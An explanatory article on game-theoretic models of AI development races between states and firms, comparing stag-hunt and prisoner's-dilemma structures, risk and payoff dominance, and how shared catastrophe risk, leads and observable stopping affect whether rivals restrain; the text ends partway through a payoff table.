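# Signalling and equilibrium selection in AI arms-race games

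## What is a stag hunt, and why might players settle for the worse outcome?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have long used it to study arms races, and some now apply it to competition between states to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In several of their models, the race has two stable outcomes, one in which both states hold back and one in which both push ahead at speed. Both states would rather hold back, but they may still end up racing. In game theory, equilibrium selection is the study of which of several stable outcomes the players reach, and signalling is the study of how one player's words and actions change what another believes. Both bear on the practical problem of how two states could leave a race that neither wants.

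The stag hunt, the simplest game of this kind, takes its name from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of men hunting a deer will catch it only if each man stays at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases it, and the others lose the deer. Rousseau gave no payoffs, but Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, assigns a hunter 3 for a hare whatever the others do, 4 for a share of the deer, and 0 for waiting for the deer alone. Everyone does best if they all hunt the deer, but hunting it is a hunter's best choice only if he can count on the others.

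Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two neighbours draining a shared meadow. Hume thought two neighbours could agree to do this because each easily learns the other's mind, but that a thousand people never could. Needing more partners does make cooperation riskier. A hunter who needs one partner and is 90 percent sure of him has a 90 percent chance of a successful hunt. If he needs ten partners and is equally and independently sure of each, the chance falls to about 35 percent. Most of what follows concerns the easier case of two players.

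### The game in numbers

Suppose that two states must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain (hold back AI development) or to race (push ahead at speed). A payoff is a number that stands for how much a state values an outcome. Each state's payoff is R when both restrain, T when it races alone, P when both race and S when it restrains alone. The letters abbreviate reward, temptation, punishment and sucker. One set of numbers will serve as the example throughout:

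| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R = 5 | S = 0 |
| **State races** | T = 4 | P = 2 |

The rival faces the same choices and payoffs. The numbers are invented, and whether a real AI race would produce payoffs in this order depends on assumptions about the technology and the prize.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic equilibrium* that game theorists care about it because, if a theory recommended any other pair, at least one player who knew the theory would have a reason to ignore the recommendation.

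Mutual restraint passes the test, since a state that switched to racing would drop from 5 to 4. So does mutual racing, since a state that switched to restraint would drop from 2 to 0. The lopsided outcomes fail. When one state races alone, the restrained state can move from 0 to 2 by racing, and the racing state can move from 4 to 5 by restraining. (There is also an equilibrium in which both states choose at random, restraining two times in three, but it is fragile: if either state came to think the other slightly more or less likely to restrain, it would stop randomising.)

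A stag hunt is any game in which R exceeds T, P exceeds S and R exceeds P. In Skyrms's hunting version, T and P are equal because a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunters do. In the example here, T is larger than P, and Skyrms counts games like this as stag hunts too. Because T is larger, a state that intends to race still prefers a restrained rival, so it has a motive to promise restraint falsely.

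The better-known prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt only in that exploiting a cooperative partner earns more than cooperating with one. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) orders the payoffs T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to exploit a cooperative partner and R is the reward for cooperating. Raising T from 4 to 6 in the table above turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then earns 6 instead of 5 against a restrained rival and 2 instead of 0 against a racing one, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium.

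The two games call for different remedies. Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that players in a prisoner's dilemma have offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect. In a stag hunt, the only reason to race is fear that the other side will.

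### How much confidence restraint requires

How much fear is enough to make a state race? Let q be the probability, in one state's estimation, that its rival will restrain. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 5q + 0(1 − q), or 5q. Racing has an expected payoff of 4q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 2q. The two are equal when 3q = 2, at q = 2/3. A state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint above two in three does better to restrain, and below that it does better to race. With the letters in place of the numbers, the required confidence is

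q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

By restraining rather than racing, a state gains R − T (here 1) if its rival restrains and loses P − S (here 2) if its rival races. The possible loss is twice the possible gain, so restraint is the better choice only if the rival is more than twice as likely to restrain as to race.

The formula leaves out the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing, R − P, which is what makes restraint attractive. Adding 100 to both R and T raises the value of mutual restraint to 105 and leaves mutual racing at 2, yet the required confidence is still two-thirds. This is because a state can choose only its own action, not the equilibrium, so its choice depends on how its two actions compare against each action the rival might take.

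This causes a conflict between two standards for judging equilibria, both from Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Mutual restraint is payoff-dominant here because each state gets 5, compared with 2 under mutual racing.

Their other standard, risk dominance, concerns how much a player loses by guessing wrong about what the other will do. Multiplying together what each player would lose by departing alone from an equilibrium gives a product, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A state loses 1 by departing alone from mutual restraint and 2 by departing alone from mutual racing. The products are therefore 1 × 1 = 1 for restraint and 2 × 2 = 4 for racing, which makes mutual racing risk-dominant.

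In a symmetric game, the product for racing is (P − S)² and the product for restraint is (R − T)². Racing has the larger product exactly when P − S exceeds R − T, so the test reduces to whether q* exceeds one half. This is the same as asking whether racing is the better choice for a state that has no idea what its rival will do and so treats restraint and racing as equally likely. Such a state expects 2.5 from restraint and 3 from racing, so it races.

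Multiplying the losses matters when the two states differ. Van Damme shows that comparing the products is equivalent to checking whether the two players' thresholds sum to more or less than one. Suppose the first state needs two-thirds confidence, as before, while the second would lose 3 by departing from mutual restraint and only 1 by departing from mutual racing. The second state's threshold is then 1/4, low enough to offset the first state's higher one. The thresholds sum to 11/12, and the products are 3 for restraint and 2 for racing, so mutual restraint is risk-dominant by either test.

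So in the running example the two standards select different equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, on the assumption that rational players can rely on one another to pursue their common interest. Van Damme does not find their arguments for this fully convincing. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, object that such arguments come close to assuming the collective rationality they ought to explain. They ask the reader to imagine a bet that pays off if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and costs a much larger sum if the stranger declines. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

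### Why a state that prefers restraint may still race

Jervis brought the stag hunt to the study of arms competition. In his ranking, as in the running example, every state's first choice is for all to disarm. Next comes being armed while others are disarmed, then an arms competition with a high risk of war, and last being disarmed while others are armed. According to Jervis, a state might still doubt the others because a rival might misunderstand the situation, lack the self-control to pass up a quick gain, or itself distrust a third party. Voicing such a doubt makes matters worse, because it gives the others a reason to expect the state that voiced it to defect.

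Small doubts can be enough to make both states race. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival's leaders want to race no matter what. If it were sure that any other leaders would restrain, q would be 0.7, just above the two-thirds it needs. But if it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that those other leaders would race out of fear, q falls to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the state races. A rival with the same worries races too, and each government gets 2 instead of 5, even though both wanted restraint.

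Jervis regards international politics as harder than Rousseau's hunt, partly because of the security dilemma, in which many of the measures that make one state safer make others less safe. A hunter who chases a hare does not threaten his companions with it. But Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size threatened any country with a coast or colonies. Such precautions change the game while the players are still deciding. They lower the payoff a rival can expect if it alone shows restraint, and they look like evidence that its restraint would not be matched.

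A state that is satisfied with the status quo may also become dissatisfied later, because leaders change and no government can bind its successors. A state may be right to trust its rival now and still want insurance against its rival's next government.

Jervis thinks the fear of being caught out matters most, and the payoff S measures it. A hunter who will starve if he does not eat today takes the hare even if he likes venison and trusts his friends. In the running example, lowering S from 0 to −7 raises the required confidence from two-thirds to nine-tenths. Jervis recalls the American argument over whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Much of the argument was about the size of S, so people who agreed about Soviet intentions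 could have taken opposite sides.

Governments also misread the game. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, on the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both spent a good deal of money building and ended up no better off than before. He concluded that Britain should build, but he never mentioned the case in which neither country builds. Leaving out that outcome, R, automatically makes racing the best choice.

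A subtler mistake is to assume that one's own good intentions are obvious. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear it. Officials who think this way will read a rival's alarm as proof of hostility and arm further. Jervis adds that the opposite error also occurs. In the 1930s, British leaders believed Germany was defending legitimate grievances and, anxious not to provoke it, treated an aggressor as merely insecure.

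### Three ways out

States stuck in mutual racing can try to change the payoffs. In the running example, a one-point change is enough to lower the required confidence from two-thirds to one half, whether it raises R to 6 or S to 1, or lowers T to 3 or P to 1. Raising S by a second point, to 2, lowers the required confidence to zero, because restraint then does as well as racing even against a rival that races, while raising R to 7 lowers it only to two-fifths. The larger effect of raising S fits Jervis's stress on vulnerability, and it can justify helping a rival in ways that look odd. Around 1960 some American defence analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since a less vulnerable rival has less to fear from holding back. Making mutual racing worse for both sides also helps. Once P falls below S, a state that ranks R above T does better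 to restrain whatever its rival does. Changing the payoffs is less dependable when each state would rather race alone than restrain together, so that T is above R. Pushing P below S then produces what game theorists call chicken, in which each side tries to look committed to racing so that the other will back down.

Repetition can change payoffs too. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma and supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another. He allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. In total, two conditional cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 2.5 each, and when a defector meets a conditional cooperator, the defector gets 4.5 and the cooperator 1.5. These payoffs form a stag hunt, and the formula above again gives a required confidence of two-thirds. Self-interested players can now sustain cooperation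 because they may meet again, but they still have to trust each other to cooperate.

The remaining solutions raise q without changing the payoffs. Jervis groups them as anything that raises each side's expectation that the other will cooperate, but they address different doubts. One doubt is about the rival's preferences. The rival may be greedy, meaning that it would race even against a state it knew to be restrained. Only evidence about what the rival wants can settle this doubt, such as a sacrifice that a greedy state would not make.

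The other doubt is about what the rival will do next. Two governments may each know that the other ranks mutual restraint first and still race, because each expects the other to. Learning more about the rival's goals would not help them. They need a reason to expect each other to change course at the same time, strong enough to raise both governments' estimates of the chance of restraint above two-thirds. Jervis suggests dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see how the other acted in the last one before risking much on the next.

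## When does an AI race have the structure of a stag hunt?

Raising two governments' confidence in each other helps only in a stag hunt, where R exceeds T. Some heads of AI companies claim to have such preferences. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought so. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

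A player in a stag hunt would answer this way, but so would a player in a prisoner's dilemma who hoped the others would pause while he carried on. Hassabis and Amodei also speak for companies, whose interests differ from those of states. Several researchers have instead tried to work out the payoffs from assumptions about the technology, and have arrived at different games.

### The head start and the shared danger

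*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, contains the simplest of these models. Two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each chooses either to restrain, by keeping to a baseline pace, or to race, by accelerating and giving less attention to risk.

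One of the two countries gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If one races alone, the restrained country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country races, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the system and conflict between great powers.

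A country that races alone raises its chance of finishing first by 0.5 − x, and finishing first instead of second is worth A − B, so the expected gain from a head start is g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). The four payoffs are R = (A + B)/2, T = R + g − c, P = R − c and S = R − g − c. P always exceeds S by g, and R always exceeds P by c, so only the order of R and T can change. If c is smaller than g, racing alone has a higher payoff than mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than g, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

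They do not ask which equilibrium is risk-dominant, but their payoffs determine the answer. A country loses c − g by abandoning mutual restraint alone and loses g by abandoning mutual racing alone. The formula for required confidence then gives q* = g/c, so restraint is risk-dominant only when c exceeds 2g. If c lies between g and 2g, mutual restraint is stable and both countries prefer it, but racing is risk-dominant.

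Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that g = 2. Three values of the shared cost then give three different situations:

| Shared cost c | R | T | P | S | Game | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt, racing risk-dominant | 2/3 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | −1 | Stag hunt, restraint risk-dominant | 2/5 |

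The middle row is the running example with one point added to every payoff, which doesn't change how the payoffs compare. When the cost c rises from 3 to 5, a country that breaks mutual restraint loses 3 points instead of 1. The gap between P and S stays at 2, because the cost falls on both countries once either one races. So however large c becomes, a country that is certain its rival will race does better to race as well.

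That result depends on one racing country being as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among their simplifications. If the harm is instead 3 when one country races and 4 when both do, P falls from 3 to 2 and the required confidence falls from two-thirds to one half. If the harm when both race is more than 5, restraint is the better choice even against a rival that races.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which development takes time. In each round AGI arrives with a fixed probability, and until it does the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round, so that the countries collect interim returns four times on average, and each country must stick to its first choice. With g = 2 and c = 3, a country that races alone loses 1 point when AGI arrives. If racing alone earns it more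 than an extra quarter of a point per round, the interim gains outweigh that loss and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A country whose companies profit from every new model could easily be in this position.

By contrast, restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can change course. Suppose each restrains until the other races, and then races for good. A country that races first has a head start for only one round, in which AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving, so the head start is worth 0.4 instead of 2. If interim returns are equal, mutual restraint is then an equilibrium whenever c exceeds 0.4. This includes the top row of the table, which is a prisoner's dilemma when the countries choose only once. In the middle row, the confidence a country needs that its rival will restrain conditionally, instead of racing from the start, falls from two-thirds to two-fifteenths, or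 about 13 percent. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate this figure, but it follows from their set-up. The size of the improvement depends on two doubtful assumptions, that each country sees the other accelerate within a round and that racing does not bring AGI any sooner.

### How likely catastrophe has to be

People who argue about AI races disagree more often about the probability of catastrophe than about anything like c. A variant of the game includes that probability as a parameter. Suppose that if neither state builds advanced AI, both get 0. A state that builds it first and keeps control gains W, and its rival loses L. The winner loses control of its AI with probability p, in which case both states lose D. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

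Racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the chance of catastrophe, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. Mutual restraint is worth 0. Restraint is therefore the better reply to restraint when p is above W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe rises above 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

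The loser's payoff does not appear in that condition because a state deciding whether to exploit a restrained rival is in no danger of losing to it. Fear of defeat therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much trust restraint requires. A state that restrains itself against a racing rival gives up (1 − p)(W + L)/2, which grows with L. Restraint is risk-dominant only when this is less than what the state would lose by abandoning mutual restraint, that is, when pD exceeds (1 − p)(3W + L)/2.

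With catastrophe still nine times as bad as winning is good, the point at which restraint becomes risk-dominant depends on how bad losing is. If losing is as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes risk-dominant at about an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If losing is three times as bad, the threshold is 25 percent, and if losing is as bad as catastrophe, it is 40 percent. In all three cases, the race becomes a stag hunt at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

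Two governments could therefore agree on a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and on the value of victory, and still behave differently. A government that thinks losing is as bad as winning is good needs to be 44 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same, while one that thinks losing is three times as bad needs to be 62 percent confident. A government that regards defeat as intolerable has a reason to demand more assurance before it holds back, but no reason to break an agreement once it has that assurance.

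Increasing the size of the prize, W, pushes the game towards a prisoner's dilemma. At a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, the game above is a stag hunt. If the prize doubles and nothing else changes, the game becomes a stag hunt only when that chance reaches 18 percent, so at 12 percent each state would rather race alone than have both hold back.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, 2025) disputes this conclusion. It argues that the race to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, is a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt. According to the paper, states want to race because they believe the winner would gain overwhelming power, but that belief also implies that racing is extremely dangerous. Racing raises the threat of both war between great powers and losing control of the technology. A bigger prize would then come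 with a bigger expected loss. This is a good reason not to raise W while holding everything else fixed, but it does not establish that the danger grows as fast as the prize. If the prize doubles and catastrophe becomes only 50 percent worse, the 12 percent case is still narrowly a prisoner's dilemma.

### When one state is ahead

In both games so far, the rivals are equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which chooses to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts, while a state that wins after pausing causes none. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a paused rival. A safe win is worth 1, and in the winner-takes-all version a safe loss is worth 0. The main variable is C, the harm from a catastrophe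 relative to the value of a safe win.

In this model, a state that pauses slows down to make its work completely safe, and one of the two states still wins the race. Mutual restraint therefore leads to safe superintelligence, so a state that wants the technology would find it more attractive than a permanent ban.

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both states pause, and in Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

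For two equal states, their formulas and main set of figures put the Trust world between C = 1.6 and C = 8.9. They do not work out risk dominance, but their payoffs imply that pausing is risk-dominant above about C = 2.9, which covers most of the Trust range.

Mutual racing stops being an equilibrium when the harm from catastrophe exceeds 8.9. This never happens in the basic RAND model, but here the danger depends on who wins. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. If it raced too, the overall chance of catastrophe would rise from about 12 percent to 15 percent. Above the threshold, this increase outweighs the better odds of winning.

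A lead changes the picture, as the same formulas show. The table gives the values of C at which each outcome is stable, for three sizes of lead:

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose the same | Both race | Stag hunt | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

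In the bottom row the laggard would win only 12 percent of the time if both paused, but 38 percent if it raced while the frontrunner paused. The frontrunner is likely to win either way, so it has less to gain from speed and more reason to avoid a catastrophe. At C = 3 it pauses whatever the laggard does, so the laggard races. Reassuring the laggard that the frontrunner will pause is useless here, because the laggard already expects this and races as a result.

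At C = 5 a lead has the opposite effect. Two equal states would be in a stag hunt and might end up racing. If one state has a 73 percent chance of winning, it pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival then pauses too. With these figures, no value of C produces a stag hunt once the frontrunner's chance passes about 79 percent. Trust between rivals is therefore relevant only if they are fairly close together.

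Roussel and colleagues find that states pause at a lower C when the winner's advantage is smaller or when they are less certain what it takes to build the technology. They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes since 2023. But C measures the danger relative to the prize, and governments may also have raised their estimates of the prize over the same years. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates.

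### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Root (2026) starts from the opposite view in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, which models the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but if the game is played only once, each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

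Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues on the main point, that a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible. They differ on repetition, which can support restraint in the earlier RAND model but makes matters worse in Root's. Repetition helps only if the players can punish a cheat before the cheat has benefited, as the effect of interim returns shows.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma". They study the growing gap between what AI systems can do and what people have the resources to check. Checking slows deployment, so states give it up to keep their relative position, and the world settles into a high-risk equilibrium. Their account of companies suggests that the shared danger might not restrain anyone, because whoever deploys an unchecked system keeps the gains while the harm is spread across the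 whole economy.

In the RAND model, this means that a decision-maker counts only part of c. If the true cost to a country is 3 but its government counts only a third of it, c is effectively 1 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. How plausible this is depends on the danger. Leaders may well neglect a slow loss of control over the economy, because much of the harm would fall on their successors, but they have less reason to neglect a disaster that would kill them too.

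Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a more radical objection, that even a danger both players fully take into account may not deter them. In this model, each player decides when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy successfully gains dominance and the other gets almost nothing, but a failed deployment ruins both. A player who lets the other go first therefore faces the same risk of ruin as the one who deploys, with no chance of dominance. Since ruin counts equally against deploying first and waiting, it cancels out when a player compares the two.

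The shared cost already cancels out in the game of Abraham and colleagues. With a shared cost of 3, a country facing a racing rival gets 3 by racing and 1 by restraining. With a shared cost of 50, it gets −44 by racing and −46 by restraining. Racing is better by 2 points either way, even though mutual restraint would give each country 6. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players deploy despite a negative expected value, and shows that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller disasters won't work as warnings, because they don't reduce the prize for coming first.

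Tan contrasts this result with that of Abraham and colleagues, who describe players who can still choose whether to start a race. Tan's players are already in one and take their rival's acceleration as given. Much of the disagreement is therefore about q. A player that gives its rival no chance of restraining will race in any stag hunt, however large the shared danger, because it faces that danger either way. If there is some chance that the rival will restrain, the danger counts in favour of restraint, which might avoid it altogether. In the RAND model, with a shared cost of 50, a player needs only 4 percent confidence that its rival will restrain for restraint to be the better choice.

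The cancellation also depends on a second racer adding no danger of its own. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that stays out of the race makes a safe outcome somewhat more likely even if its rival continues, so a high enough cost ends the race.

Tan's two remedies change payoffs that do not cancel. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, because only one player bears that liability. The other is to share the prize. If the winner in the RAND example had to give the loser 2 points, A would be 8 and B would be 4, and the head start would be worth 1 instead of 2. At a shared cost of 3, the required confidence would fall from two-thirds to one-third. It is harder to make a state pay after a catastrophe than a company, so sharing the prize looks more practical between governments, provided the winner keeps its promise.

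### Whether a race can stop once it has begun

Tan treats the rival's racing as fixed, but a rival that sees a state stop may stop too. Suppose that in the running example one state restrains first, visibly and for good. Its rival now gets 5 by restraining and 4 by racing, so it restrains. The first state can foresee this, so it restrains and gets 5 rather than racing and getting 2. Moving in turn removes the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma it would achieve nothing, because the rival would race and get 6.

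In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh develop this idea for two firms and suggest that it may also apply to states. Both firms advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and each can stop only once. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the risk of a disaster that would end all profits, and the risk disappears once both firms have stopped. While the risk is low compared with the profits from progress, each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does. Later, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does.

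If both firms are rational, each knows that the other is, and each sees at once when the other stops, then in equilibrium they never develop the technology past a certain ceiling, the level at which a firm would not want to continue even if its rival stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone. Each firm can therefore bring about the outcome both want by stopping first, which a player in a stag hunt cannot do when choosing without seeing the other's choice.

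The result weakens when the firms are less well informed. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium again. Doubt about whether the rival is rational can weaken the result more. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be facing an irrational rival that never stops. In their illustrative example, news of a stop takes two units of time on average. If each firm thinks the other has less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, coordination on stopping becomes likely, and at 50 percent two rational firms have at most about a 4 percent chance of racing for ever.

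These thresholds are low because, in this example, racing forever is worth only about an eighth as much as stopping at once. Even a small chance of agreement therefore justifies the risk of stopping. If the gap were smaller, the firms would need more trust in each other to take that risk.

Stopping for good is also a stronger commitment than most governments could make. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down and speed up as they like. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's technology is above the threshold. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with the threshold.

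The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and above 1 pacing survives and all-out racing does not. (These results cover strategies that depend only on the current state of the race.)

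The lower boundary is the point at which pacing together becomes worth more to each firm than racing together. In the running example's notation, restraint requires only R > P. The stricter condition, R > T, is unnecessary because a firm that breaks away will soon face a rival that is racing too. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the risk never rises past the upper boundary, firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both value it at least as much as mutual racing at every stage. Each firm does this by threatening to race forever after any breach. A temptation that would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma therefore need not prevent restraint if the other firm can see a breach and respond. Hidden progress weakens the threat because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

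More intense rivalry widens the range of risk over which the race is a stag hunt. If a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits at a rate of 1.8 instead of 1, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Advancing together now brings the firms very little, so they prefer to pace at much lower levels of risk. The upper boundary stays at 1 because each firm still gains as much as before from its own progress, and racing therefore remains the best reply to racing up to the same level of risk.

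Faster safety progress helps with both problems. If safety advances at three-quarters of the firms' top speed instead of half, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A steady risk of 0.6, which previously allowed both outcomes, would then rule out all-out racing. In this model, safety research makes individual systems less dangerous and also changes which game the firms are playing.

### What the disagreement turns on

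When states choose once and at the same time, whether the race is a stag hunt depends on how the gain from racing alone compares with the part of the danger that each government counts as its own. Nobody has measured either quantity. The thresholds in these models come from payoffs the modellers chose and, in the case of Roussel and colleagues, from experts' guesses about catastrophe. A government can use them to work out what it would have to believe for restraint to be in its interest, but not to determine whether the actual race between the United States and China is a stag hunt.

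States that can observe and respond to each other can sustain restraint if a breach would draw a response before it brought victory. This can hold even when each state would be tempted to race alone in a single round. If AGI could arrive suddenly, or one state could finish in secret, each state again faces a one-off choice made without seeing the other's move. That favours Tan's pessimism, since each side then has little reason to expect its own restraint to influence the other. How well states learn and respond in practice is partly a behavioural question, which evolutionary models of AI races treat separately.

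The condition also has to hold for both states. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries assess the dangers in the same way, but acknowledge that real countries may not. Suppose that in their example one government puts the shared cost at 5 and the other puts it at 1. The second has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so it races whatever the first does. The first prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, but if it knows what its rival believes, it expects the rival to race. It then gets 1 by racing and −1 by restraining, so it races too.

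## Which equilibrium would rational states choose without communicating?

Suppose two governments know they are in a stag hunt with the payoffs of the running example, and each must choose without hearing from the other. The case for expecting restraint is that mutual restraint gives each government 5, while mutual racing gives each 2. Both are rational and know that the other is, so each should be able to see that the other also prefers mutual restraint.

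This reasoning is hard to resist in an even simpler game, Hi-Lo. Two players each choose high or low. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. More than 96 percent of people in experiments coordinate on high, according to *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014). Yet the usual assumptions of game theory do not imply that rational players will choose high, as Gold and Colman (2018) explain in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. Each player has a reason to choose high only if the other has one, so the reasoning is circular. The stag hunt has the same problem, plus a penalty for a player who shows restraint alone.

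Harsanyi and Selten avoided the circular reasoning by taking it as an axiom that payoff dominance has priority, but they were uneasy about doing so. In the postscript to their book, which Van Damme quotes, they concede that players will not in general reach the better equilibrium unless payoff dominance is part of their idea of rationality from the start.

An argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann prompted this concession. Even a state that intends to race would rather face a restrained rival, so it would propose mutual restraint whatever its plans, and the proposal is no evidence of what they are. If an explicit agreement gives neither state reason to expect restraint from the other, it is hard to see how silently noticing a common interest could.

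Aumann's argument eventually persuaded Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses this to estimate how likely each equilibrium is, and takes the most likely one as the solution. He looks for the least risky equilibrium, regardless of which one pays more. According to Pulford and colleagues, a more general reason for the change was that Harsanyi had come to accept that payoff dominance gives a player no reason to choose any particular strategy.

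Aumann's argument is narrower than Harsanyi's conclusion, though. It implies that a proposal cannot create confidence, but two governments that already expected restraint from each other would still exercise it.

Gold and Colman offer a different argument for the better equilibrium. People sometimes ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", and two players who reason as a team will pick mutual restraint and each do their part. This solves the problem if both players know that both reason this way. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can prove it rational to identify with a group, and think moral reasons for doing so are more promising. The condition is demanding for rival states. A self-interested government that expects its rival to race unless the rival reasons as a team would choose restraint only if it were more than two-thirds confident that the rival does reason that way.

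Pulford and colleagues propose that players act as if their rival will foresee their choice and make its best reply. A state that reasons this way expects 5 from restraint and 2 from racing, so it restrains. This reasoning would be sound if the rival could see the choice first, but here it can't. A state will race if it expects its rival to choose at random, or if it expects its rival to make that assumption about it.

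### How small errors remove one equilibrium

All of these arguments assume that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that each government knows them exactly, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, dropped this assumption. In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player sees them with a small private error. They proved that rational players in games with two players and two actions must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as these errors shrink towards zero.

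The running example can show how this works. Let C be the expected cost of a catastrophe to a state that races, and suppose for now that a restrained state escapes this cost. The payoffs are:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 5 | 0 |
| **State races** | 7 − C | 5 − C |

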